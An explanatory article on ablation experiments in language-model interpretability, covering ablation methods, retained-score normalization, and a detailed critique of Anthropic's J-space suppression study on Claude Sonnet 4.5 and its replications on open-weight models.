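# What a selective deficit after ablation shows about a model component's function

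## What ablation is, and the three outcomes it can have

Ablation is an experiment in which researchers switch off one part of a neural network, run the network again, and measure which tasks it can no longer do. The word comes from biology, and Allen Newell brought it into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He did so because engineers can build every part of a system and still not know how much each part contributes to the whole. The problem is worse with today's language models, because training shaped their parts and nobody designed them. Neurologists face a similar problem when they infer from a patient's brain injury what the injured tissue used to do.

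Sometimes ablation impairs some abilities and spares others. In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They suppressed the "J-space" of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, a small set of internal patterns that dispose the model to say particular words. The model could still write fluently and classify text, but it failed at problems that need several unwritten steps of reasoning. Whether this result shows that the J-space is a general mechanism for reasoning depends on what else could have produced the same pattern of losses.

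### The residual stream and its components

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long list of numbers, a vector, at each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that

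x(next layer) = x + F(x),

where x is the vector as the layer finds it and F is whatever the layer computes. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and a block of simple units called neurons (the MLP block) transforms the information at each position separately. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the usual equations to show that the heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs together. An experimenter can therefore ablate a single head by removing its output from the sum. This leaves the outputs of the other heads in that layer unchanged, although later layers will then compute from a different vector.

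The residual stream is a vector of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so layers can write to different directions in it without interfering with one another. Each layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A direction can therefore be worth ablating even though it belongs to no single head or neuron.

"Component" here means any part of a network that an experimenter can remove separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a set of directions in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. These units differ greatly in size. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) each contain between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Some newer models also replace the single shared residual stream with several streams mixed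 by learned matrices, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods do not carry over directly to these models.

### Ways of removing a component

Later layers take the component's output as input, so every ablation has to put some value in its place. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a large set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Projecting out a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along that direction. For an activation h and a direction v of length one, the result is h − (h·v)v. This amounts to zero ablation of a direction, and the J-space study used it to remove its patterns.

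In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), Li and Janson say ablation is meant to show how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They require a full ablation to leave the rest of the model unchanged and to replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, but adding random noise to the output does not, because some of the original signal survives. Their own method searches for the constant that reduces performance the least. They reason that any extra damage from a worse constant comes from the constant and doesn't show what the component was contributing.

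In papers that propose a new network design, "ablation" often has a different meaning: training a fresh network without the part. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared the two kinds of ablation on convolutional networks, an older design, which had to label every position in a long sequence. On simulated genomes, cutting certain blocks out of a trained network reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as training a network without them. On real human genomes, it reduced accuracy 16.1 times as much. The blocks were meant to widen the span of positions the network could take into account, but they also contained normalization layers that passed a summary of the entire sequence to every position. Cutting out the blocks removed part of that route, while a network trained without them got the summary through its remaining layers. Both measurements were correct, but only the network trained with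 the blocks depended heavily on them, and much of that dependence had nothing to do with their intended purpose.

From here on, ablation means removing a component from a trained model while it runs. The experiment measures what this particular network relies on, which may be more than the task requires.

### Measuring what survives: the retained score

Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and an ablation lowers its score to 55%. On a second test, where the model has to write its own answer, the same ablation lowers its score from 85% to 42.5%. The drops are 30 and 42.5 points, so the ablation seems to have reduced performance more on the second test.

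It has not. Guessing earns 25% on the four-option test and practically nothing on the free-answer test. A fair comparison asks what share of the above-chance performance is left:

R = (ablated − chance) / (intact − chance).

This gives (55 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.5 for the multiple-choice test and 42.5 / 85 = 0.5 for the free-answer test. R is the retained score, where 1 means that the ablation did not lower the score and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. Public rankings of language models make a similar correction when they combine tests. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes the method behind one such leaderboard, which starts by subtracting the random baseline from each score.

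The correction matters because tests of routine abilities often offer a few fixed options, while tests of reasoning often ask for a free answer. In that case, raw drops in score will make reasoning look more fragile than it is, and an experimenter could report a selective loss that is partly an artefact of the answer format.

Comparing how many items different models lose can also mislead, because the intact models may start from different scores. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that damaged a range of models and tested them on 15 short-answer items. The median lesion lowered the scores of the recent Qwen3.5 models by 8.5 items and those of the older models by only 4. But the intact Qwen3.5 models answered 13 or 14 items correctly, and the older ones between 6 and 10. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the newer models lost roughly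 63% of their original score and the older ones about half. Most of the apparent difference in brittleness therefore came from the newer models' higher starting scores.

R is undefined when the intact model scores at chance. In the same study, the intact Llama-2 models repeated none of five items word for word, so R for exact repetition is zero divided by zero. When the intact model scores only just above chance, R is defined but means little. If it scores 30% on a four-option test, a two-point change in the score after ablation moves R by 0.4. R can also fall below zero. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) applies the same formula to models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using prediction error in place of accuracy and removing parts of the prompt instead of parts of the network. Deleting the instructions increased the error only slightly,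 but masking what the participants had seen and the feedback they had received made the predictions worse than guessing, which gives a negative R.

### Three outcomes and four hypotheses

With R measured on a range of tasks, the results of an ablation fall roughly into three kinds.

A selective deficit is a large loss on some tasks with little or no loss on others. Li and Subramani compared addition with other tasks, one at a time, and each time removed the components that mattered for addition but not for the other task. Accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks, which is close to a selective deficit.

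In a total collapse, the model fails at nearly everything, including producing fluent text. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. Disabling one type of weight matrix in the MLP blocks of the first 13 layers cut the model's responses to about a twenty-seventh of their usual length and left only punctuation. Random lesions of the same size did not shorten the responses. This control is useful for any ablation, because removing enough of a network will degrade it regardless of what the removed parts did.

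A null result means the ablation caused no measurable change. Null results are common when the component is small. In 2019 Michel and colleagues tested BERT, an early language model, by switching off its 144 attention heads one at a time, and found that most contributed very little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026).

Experimenters want to learn from these outcomes what kind of thing a component is. It may be a general mechanism, which serves many unrelated tasks and contents, though not necessarily every task. It may be a narrow part with one purpose, such as adding numbers. It may be infrastructure that the model needs for every task. Or it may be an epiphenomenon, a state that the model's processing produces but that doesn't affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the J-space study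 for general readers, compares an epiphenomenon to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

Each hypothesis comes with an obvious prediction, and each prediction can fail.

| Hypothesis | Outcome it predicts at first sight | One way the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| General mechanism | Selective deficit across many unrelated tasks | Other components do the same job, so nothing changes |
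| Narrow special-purpose part | Selective deficit on one task or a family of similar tasks | The test battery leans heavily on that one skill, so the deficit looks broad |
| Indispensable infrastructure | Total collapse | The ablation only weakens it, and the hardest tasks fail first |
| Epiphenomenon | Null result | The value put in its place upsets later layers, so tasks fail anyway |

The back-up in the first row takes two forms. With redundancy, two or more components can each do the job, so removing one changes nothing. With self-repair, other components change what they do within the same run and make up for part of the loss. Narrow parts can also go undetected. Li and Subramani used an automated method to find the neurons that matter most for a small grammatical puzzle, working out that "Mary gave the apple to" should end with "John" when the sentence began with both names. Removing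 those neurons left accuracy unchanged.

The exception for epiphenomena is the least intuitive of the four, because it means that removing an inert component can harm the model. All components write to the same residual stream. If one of them normally adds a steady background value that no later layer particularly uses, setting it to zero still gives those layers a vector unlike those they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zero ablation of an irrelevant component can do harm, and why mean ablation does less damage. The ablation method can therefore change the outcome as well as the size of the loss.

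For these reasons, the outcome of an ablation is much weaker evidence for a hypothesis than the hypothesis's predictions suggest. A selective deficit is consistent with the component being a general mechanism, a narrow part that the chosen tasks happen to share, or infrastructure that the ablation only partly damaged. It is even consistent with an epiphenomenon, if removing it disturbed the rest of the model and some tasks tolerate disturbance better than others.

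### Two senses of "general"

The word "general" can mean two things. An office's power supply is general because all work depends on it, so a power cut stops everything. The photocopier is general because people from every department use it, for documents on any subject, but only when they need a copy. If it breaks, people can still make phone calls and write letters, but jobs across the office that seem unrelated at first come to a halt.

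If a model uses a component for everything it does, removing that component should cause performance to collapse on every task. Here, "general mechanism" means a component that the model uses for many unrelated tasks, but not for all of them. Only this second kind of generality predicts a selective deficit, so a component can be general even if the model can still do many things without it.

Li and Subramani show how easily a general deficit can be mistaken for a selective one. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, they found the heads and MLP blocks that mattered most in five models. Removing a task's own set hurt performance on it more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, but that doesn't show the set is specific to the task. They therefore also removed the sets chosen for the other tasks. With one of their two methods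 for choosing components, a task's own set did only 0.7 percentage points more damage, on average, than the other tasks' sets; with the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the selected components were the same from task to task, and a component can matter for addition because it matters for tasks in general.

In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. Li and Subramani call such blocks shared infrastructure. Earlier researchers had found the same attention heads at work in two different tasks and inferred that the tasks share an algorithm. Overlap alone cannot support that inference, because components that every task needs, whatever its algorithm, would overlap in the same way. Distinguishing the two cases requires tasks that survive the ablation. The result also depends on the size of the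 units ablated. When Li and Subramani selected single neurons instead of heads and blocks, ablating a task's own set did 27 to 29 points more damage to that task than ablating the other tasks' sets.

### Automatic and deliberative tasks

If only some tasks need a general mechanism, those tasks should differ from the rest in some identifiable way. The J-space study draws the line between automatic processing and what it calls "flexible" cognition. As a working distinction, an automatic task is routine and should not require the model to hold an intermediate result for flexible use. In a deliberative task, the model has to work out an intermediate result and pass it to whatever operation the context requires.

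Anthropic's summary gives two example tasks that both depend on the language of the same passage of Spanish prose. Continuing the passage is automatic. The model has to write in Spanish, so it must be using information about the language somewhere, but its training data gave it an enormous amount of practice at continuing a text in the same language. Naming a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage is deliberative. The passage never states that it is in Spanish, so the model has to identify the language and then use the result to look up an author.

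The labels come from human psychology and fit language models only loosely. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that it is not always obvious in advance which tasks will need the J-space, and suggests that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. That definition may be useful for some purposes, but it would make it true by definition that automatic tasks survive the ablation. The distinction can help explain the result only if researchers sort the tasks before the ablation, by whether each needs an intermediate result, and then accept the retained scores, whatever they are.

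## Suppressing the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Wes Gurnee and fifteen co-authors found the J-space by measuring which directions in Claude's residual stream make the model likely to say particular words, a method they describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-space has no layer, neuron or attention head of its own, so what their ablation removed depends on that measurement.

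### The Jacobian lens

A change to the residual stream at one layer and one token position passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position. It also alters the final vectors at later positions through the attention heads. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, and the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, describes that effect. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector.

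In a single prompt, this matrix mixes a general tendency with a local one. Take the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Here a representation of *spider* pushes the model towards "8", but in most other texts it would do nothing of the kind. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged the matrices over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text resembling the model's training data:

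J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t,

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Effects that recur across contexts survive the averaging, while effects peculiar to one prompt mostly cancel. Because the average includes later positions, it also captures words the model might say further on. (For Sonnet 4.5 the researchers measured effects on the vector just before the last layer, since including that layer sometimes added noise.)

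The last step scores every token with the model's own output matrix, called the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its own output step, and softmax converts the scores into proportions that add up to one. The lens uses a single matrix in place of all the remaining layers and produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, averaged over contexts.

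In one test, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". In the earlier layers where the lens gave readable results, the top entries included *arithmetic* and *math*. Later layers showed *nine*, then *seven*, and the last few showed the rest of the word "crookedly". The model's written output contained nothing about arithmetic.

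Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token in the vocabulary. The researchers call these rows J-lens vectors. Pushing the model's activations along the vector for *spider*, for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The researchers tested both lenses on two-hop questions, which the model can answer only by first working out something unstated, and removed each lens's direction for the unstated word. Removing the J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction. The J-lens is therefore the better guide to what to ablate, at least on questions of this kind.

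### From J-lens vectors to the J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors therefore overlap, and together they typically span the whole stream, so projecting out all of them would erase everything in it. The J-space must be narrower than their span.

The researchers define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. As a simpler example, suppose three arrows are drawn from one point on a sheet of paper. Combining them freely, one could reach any point on the sheet. Using only one arrow at a time and never going backwards, one could reach only the points along three lines. The J-space is a similar construction in thousands of dimensions, with up to 25 arrows at a time.

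Most of an activation lies outside the J-space. Its J-space component is the sparse combination of J-lens vectors closest to it, which a search procedure finds. In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once in the median case, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. These figures apply to a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers and mainly shows the next word in later ones.

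### What the ablation removes

The researchers projected out the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, in every layer of a chosen range. The ablation removes whichever potential words are most active at the time, so the vectors change from one position to the next, whereas an attention head is the same part of the network whatever the input. Anthropic overstates the procedure when it describes it as deleting the J-space entirely, because ten vectors are fewer than half of those typically active.

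The researchers did not ablate the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens in an undisturbed run, because removing the direction for an answer could block that answer without affecting the reasoning behind it. In the spider prompt, where the model is about to answer "8", the ablation can remove *spider* but not "8".

Light, medium and heavy ablation differ in the range of layers they cover. The range matters because a later layer can recompute what the ablation removed at an earlier one.

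As a control, the researchers projected out ten random directions over the medium range. This control is weaker than it looks, because removing ten random directions may remove very little of the activation. In a residual stream with d dimensions, it removes on average 10/d of the activation's squared length. That is about 0.2% for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions.

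*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar ablation and measured how far removing J-space directions and removing random directions each moved the residual stream. On Qwen3.6-27B, removing the J-space directions moved it about five times as far. On two of Google's Gemma models, the two edits were of similar size. A random-direction control therefore rules out the number of directions removed as the cause of a deficit, but it may not rule out the size of the disturbance. The Claude study's control also covers only the medium range of ablation, while its most dramatic result comes from heavy ablation.

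### Two-hop questions and ordinary text

That result concerns two-hop questions like the one about the spider. The intact model answered nearly all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to near zero under heavy ablation.

The researchers then ran the ablated model on ordinary documents and checked at each position whether its most likely next token matched the intact model's. At most positions, the ablation disturbed the prediction much less than it had on the two-hop questions. The comparison is loose, because the two-hop test measured the share of correct answers and this one measured agreement with the intact model. Still, a model that had broken down could not have kept predicting ordinary text this way.

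The ablation did change some predictions on ordinary text. In one passage containing a species name, the intact model inferred the nationality of the botanist behind the name, which the passage did not state, and this inference affected its prediction of the next word. In examples like this one, the ten removed directions often stood for words related to the inference. After the ablation, the model still gave a fluent and plausible continuation, but it was one that would suit such texts in general and no longer reflected what the model had inferred about the botanist.

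Other examples followed the same pattern. In one, the prediction depended on the historical setting of a quoted speech. In another, it depended on whether the passage was discussing the diagnostic use of an imaging technique or its physics. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the disruption, so they don't show how common it is. They do complicate the idea that continuing a text is an automatic task, because although it is automatic at most positions, at some it requires a conclusion about the context that the text doesn't state, and the ablation disrupts the prediction at those positions.

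### The fourteen tasks

The researchers tested the ablated model on fourteen tasks, counting one set of mathematics problems twice because the model answered it in two ways. They compared its scores with those of two intact models, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Task | What the model has to do | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the answer to an exam question | At or near intact, even under heavy ablation |
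| Odd-one-out | Pick the item that does not belong | At or near intact, even under heavy ablation |
| SQuAD | Extract an answer from a passage | At or near intact, even under heavy ablation |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | At or near intact, even under heavy ablation |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | At or near intact, even under heavy ablation |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text whose letters have all shifted along the alphabet | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
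| Analogy | Complete an analogy | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarization | Write a summary | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Answer by way of an unstated intermediate | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Translate a text | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnet writing | Write a sonnet | Well below intact Haiku 4.5 |
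| GSM8K, answered directly | Solve a mathematics word problem without written steps | Much more affected than with written steps |
| GSM8K, written steps | Solve the same problem step by step on the page | Much more robust than the direct version |

After ten directions per position were removed from its residual stream, Sonnet 4.5 performed worse than the smaller Haiku model on seven of the tasks.

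The researchers did not subtract chance from the scores in the battery, so these are not retained scores. This makes little difference for the five spared tasks, because both measures are close to 1 when a score has hardly changed.

GSM8K provides the cleanest comparison because both versions use the same problems. Another experiment suggests what the model has to keep track of when it answers directly. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and followed the lens's ranking through the layers. The number 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the model, 42 replaced it about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked first only in the final layers. A model that writes out its working can read "21" back as an ordinary token. The researchers conclude that written steps do some of the work that the J-space would otherwise do.

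Sonnets may depend on the J-space for a similar reason. As Claude completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed *fight* at the start of the second line, several words before the model wrote it. Ablating such a word could remove the model's plan for the rhyme. The exemption for likely next tokens gives little protection here, because the rhyme comes at the end of the line.

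Other results fit the distinction between automatic and deliberative tasks less well. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the abilities that seem automatic, and according to Anthropic's summary, the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. Performance on MMLU, which tests a great deal of factual knowledge, survives, but the score on TriviaQA, which also tests factual knowledge, falls below Haiku's. The translation result is also surprising, since a model that has read vast amounts of multilingual text might be expected to translate automatically.

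The model chooses an answer or copies one from a passage in all five spared tasks, but it has to compose one in the seven tasks where its performance falls below Haiku's. Differences in answer format and difficulty might therefore account for part of the pattern.

### The loss of experiential language

The same kind of ablation also changed how Claude writes about experience. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the ten most active J-lens directions as the models responded, this time only in layers between 38% and 54% of the way through the model. A language model graded the responses on three yes-or-no questions about experiential language, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score.

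The score dropped sharply in all three models. The responses were still fluent but had become detached and mechanical. Disturbances of the same size in other directions left the score near its usual level, so size alone does not explain the drop. This comparison is a stronger control than removing random directions.

The effect extended beyond Claude's descriptions of itself. The researchers asked the models to describe a person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. With the J-space ablated, the descriptions were still detailed but read more like logs of events. The ablation also reduced experiential language in ordinary short stories, while the graded quality of the writing fell only slightly.

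This result is hard to explain as a failure of reasoning. Describing how someone feels on opening a letter does not obviously require a chain of intermediate results, and the models could still describe the scene and tell a story. If the J-space is a general mechanism, it would supply content for many kinds of writing as well as for reasoning, and this result could be a sign of that breadth.

A simpler possible explanation is that removing the J-lens vectors for *thinking* and *feeling* may have directly reduced the use of related words. By construction, J-lens vectors are directions that make the model more likely to say particular words. During the intact models' narrations, *thinking* was among the lens's top ten words in 58% of the position and layer combinations examined, and *feeling* in 17%. The exemption for likely next tokens reduces this direct effect on vocabulary, but it doesn't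 cover words that the model would have used a sentence later.

A second ablation, which removed no J-lens vectors, supports a link to the J-space. The researchers identified attention heads that are especially good at copying J-space content from one token position to another, and switched off the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers. This reproduced about a third of the drop in experiential language, while switching off as many random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The effect evidently doesn't depend on one way of damaging the model, but the simple explanation is still possible, since these heads may also carry the disposition to use certain words.

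When the researchers removed more directions, or extended the ablation to later layers, the responses tended to become incoherent. For this kind of writing, then, the ablation was selective only within a certain range of strengths. The researchers found no such range in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the four models, where coherence suffered before the character of the responses changed at all. The nearly intact stories come from a fairly narrow ablation, so they do not show that the models could write equally well with more of the J-space removed.

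### How the researchers interpret the pattern

The researchers conclude that, without its J-space, the model can still parse text, classify it and extract passages from it, but can no longer form an abstract description of the context or produce new content that depends on that description.

They connect this to global workspace theory, an account of the human brain in which many specialised processes work separately and share selected information through a common workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), also describes several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. On this view, the impaired tasks differ in subject, but each requires one part of the model to use information that another part has produced.

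*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* generalizes this into the rule that the model uses the J-space for deliberative tasks, where the use of an intermediate result depends on the context, and bypasses it for automatic ones. The rule draws on separate experiments in which the researchers swapped the language or line width represented in the J-space, and it fits the two-hop questions well. The spider prompt could have been about the animal's diet or habitat, so whatever part of the model identifies the animal has to make the result available to many possible next steps.

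The researchers admit that they don't know how general this rule is and cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They say a fuller account would either make such predictions possible or replace the distinction between flexible and automatic tasks with something more precise. This limits what the battery can prove. The failures on TriviaQA and translation can be made to fit the rule after the fact, by supposing that these tasks involve more flexible processing than they seem to, but the rule did not predict them.

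Some tasks may be spared because they rely on parts of the model's workspace that the ablation leaves in place. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. *Photosynthesis* and *blackmail* each take more than one token in Claude's vocabulary, and the lens shows *blackmail* only as fragments such as *black*. The researchers think the J-space is an incomplete approximation of the model's true workspace. If they are right, the deficit may look more selective than it would if the whole workspace were removed.

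### Repetitions on other models

The fourteen-task battery covers Sonnet 4.5, and the experiential-language result extends to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on Claude because they have no access to its activations, but they can run them on open-weight models. The interpretability platform Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest being a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Two groups have since run ablations similar to the original, but neither repeated the battery.

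In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) removed ten J-lens directions at a time from the middle layers of Qwen3.6-27B. Of the answers the model had previously got right, 64% were still right, compared with 97% when they removed ten directions belonging to random words. The J-space directions therefore matter in this model too, although the loss is much smaller than Claude's near-total failure on two-hop questions. The models, prompts and layer ranges all differ, so the gap does not show that Qwen relies less on its J-space.

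The experiment also cannot show a selective deficit, because it measured how many correct answers stayed correct and included no routine task, such as classifying sentiment, that the ablation might have spared. Removing only the direction for the answer itself left just 53% of Qwen's answers correct. Ablations therefore need to exempt words that the model is about to say, or an experimenter could mistake difficulty in saying the answer for difficulty in working it out.

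Wang and Reid also tested two models that run the same layers repeatedly. One, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times. When they removed one concept's direction during the second pass, all 42 answers stayed correct because the later passes restored what was missing. When they removed ten directions during that pass, only six answers stayed correct. If they had tried removing only one direction, they might have concluded that the second pass was unimportant.

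Dawlah and colleagues tested a more specific ability, which is keeping track of who did what to whom. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts, so a list of active words cannot tell them apart. The researchers asked three models which person had performed an action. As a comparison task, they asked which person matched a professional cue. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model, and calculated

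deficit = (share of the role margin lost) − (share of the recall margin lost).

The margin is the log-odds the model assigns to the correct person over the other. A positive deficit means the ablation weakened the model's grasp of roles more than its recall of the people involved.

Ablating the token naming the person in Gemma-3-27B-IT produced a clear deficit of 0.275, compared with 0.006 for removing random directions. Accuracy fell from 99% to 74% on the role question but stayed at 92% on the recall question. The result recurred with three versions of the lens. In this model, at least, a J-space ablation can impair one ability while largely sparing a closely matched one.

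Qwen3.6-27B had a deficit of only 0.014. Gemma-3-12B lost accuracy on the role question, but its recall also fell, so the loss was not specific to roles. Ablating the last token of the sentence made almost no difference in any of the three models.

Dawlah and colleagues argue that the positive result on Gemma-3-27B-IT shows that their method can detect an effect, and that the other two models therefore lack one. This goes too far, because a method that works on one model may still miss an effect in another, particularly when it ablates a single layer and later layers can recompute what is missing. The original study ablated a range of layers. Dawlah and colleagues also note that Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, so either difference could explain its result. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, since Qwen3.6-27B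 has about as many parameters and showed almost no deficit.

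## How automatic behaviour can bypass a mechanism that many tasks share

A model can do some tasks without a general mechanism if the information for them travels by another route. Wes Gurnee and co-authors explain their selective deficit this way in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On their account, a result goes through the J-space when its use depends on the context. But when the use hardly varies, as when Spanish text continues in Spanish, training can build a circuit for that one job that does not need the J-space.

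### A toy system with two routes

Suppose a system reads Spanish and French passages equally often and has two kinds of task. It must continue each passage in the same language, and it must answer questions about that language, such as what it is called or who wrote famous novels in it.

Let s be +1 for a Spanish passage and −1 for a French one. The system writes s along two perpendicular directions of length one, a and c, so its activation is

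h = s·a + s·c.

The circuit that continues the text reads only h·a. Every circuit that answers questions reads h·c. Each circuit treats a positive number as Spanish and anything else as French. In the intact system, h·a and h·c both equal s, so it scores 100% on everything.

Projecting out c leaves h − (h·c)c = s·a. The continuation circuit still reads s and scores 100%. The question circuits read zero and answer as if every passage were French, so they are right only on the French half and score 50%, which is chance. The retained score is 1 for continuing the text and 0 for every kind of question.

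The system still has the information after the ablation, because s remains in the activation along a. The question circuits fail only because they do not read that direction. A selective deficit can therefore show which route a task depends on without showing that the model has lost information.

A swap, which reverses the sign along c, gives a more distinctive result than an ablation. The activation becomes s·a − s·c. The continuation circuit is unaffected, but the question circuits now get every passage wrong, for a retained score of (0 − 50) / (100 − 50) = −1. An ablation reduces these circuits to chance, whereas a swap makes them give a particular wrong answer that the experimenter can predict and that general damage would be unlikely to produce.

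### When a shared format pays

The toy system's designer gave it a shared channel, but nobody designed one for Claude, so the routing account must also explain why training would produce one.

Suppose 100 circuits produce results and 100 other circuits use them. Linking every producer directly to every user takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 connections. If they all share a common format, each producer needs one connection into it and each user needs one out of it, for a total of 200. In a transformer, a connection is a learned match between the direction in which one circuit writes a result and the direction in which another reads it. Without the common format, the model would have to learn each of the 10,000 matches from training texts that use that pair of circuits, and many pairs would rarely be used.

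A common format saves nothing when a result has only one source and one use, because a direct link takes one connection and the common format takes two. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts about Jordan before it is clear which will be needed. Many later circuits might use *basketball*, and many other names might lead to it, so it is efficient for the model to keep one consistent direction for the concept. But if a circuit reads the concept only when one specific other circuit has produced it, Nanda writes, it "may not use the shared direction". His argument is about efficiency, and he grants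 that a model could conceivably organise itself in other ways.

Tasks can also compete for space in a shared channel. Gurnee and co-authors asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about two things at once. When both were simple concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared in the lens at the same token about as often as chance would predict. When one was a concept and the other was the calculation 3² − 2, a token that showed one also showed the other only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control. The answer to the calculation reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model had only the calculation to think about. If calculations compete for space like this, a model has some reason to keep routine work out of the J-space.

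The activation patterns outside the J-space seem to serve routine processing. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of recurring patterns called features. Excluding features that simply drive the next word, no more than about 15% of features at any layer aligned with the J-space. Those outside it included features for the variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. A model needs this information to process text correctly, but it seldom has to pass it to an unexpected operation.

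### The same information in both kinds of task

The best evidence for two routes comes from experiments in which an automatic task and a deliberative task use the same fact about the same text. If the same intervention affects the two tasks differently, the content of the text cannot explain the difference.

In the first experiment, the researchers took eight prose passages whose language is evident but never stated. For each passage, they asked the model to do four kinds of task, which were naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting whether it changes language partway through. They then swapped the passage's language for another in the J-space. To do this, they measured how much of each language's J-lens vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

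When the researchers swapped Spanish for French, the model identified the Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its answers also changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour" and, for the currency before the euro, from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the answers followed the swap on essentially every trial. However, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text.

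The word *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the study, interprets the result to mean that the model has two routes for using the same fact, and that the swap disrupts only the one that serves report and flexible reasoning. On this reading, when the model continues the passage, the word *Spanish* in the J-space would accompany the continuation without influencing it.

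That interpretation is probably right, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it, because the researchers applied the swap only at the tokens of the question. The J-space at the tokens of the passage still contained *Spanish*, and attention heads could have retrieved the language from there when the model continued the text. The broader ablation described earlier makes that explanation less likely, since it covered every position and still left most predictions on ordinary text intact.

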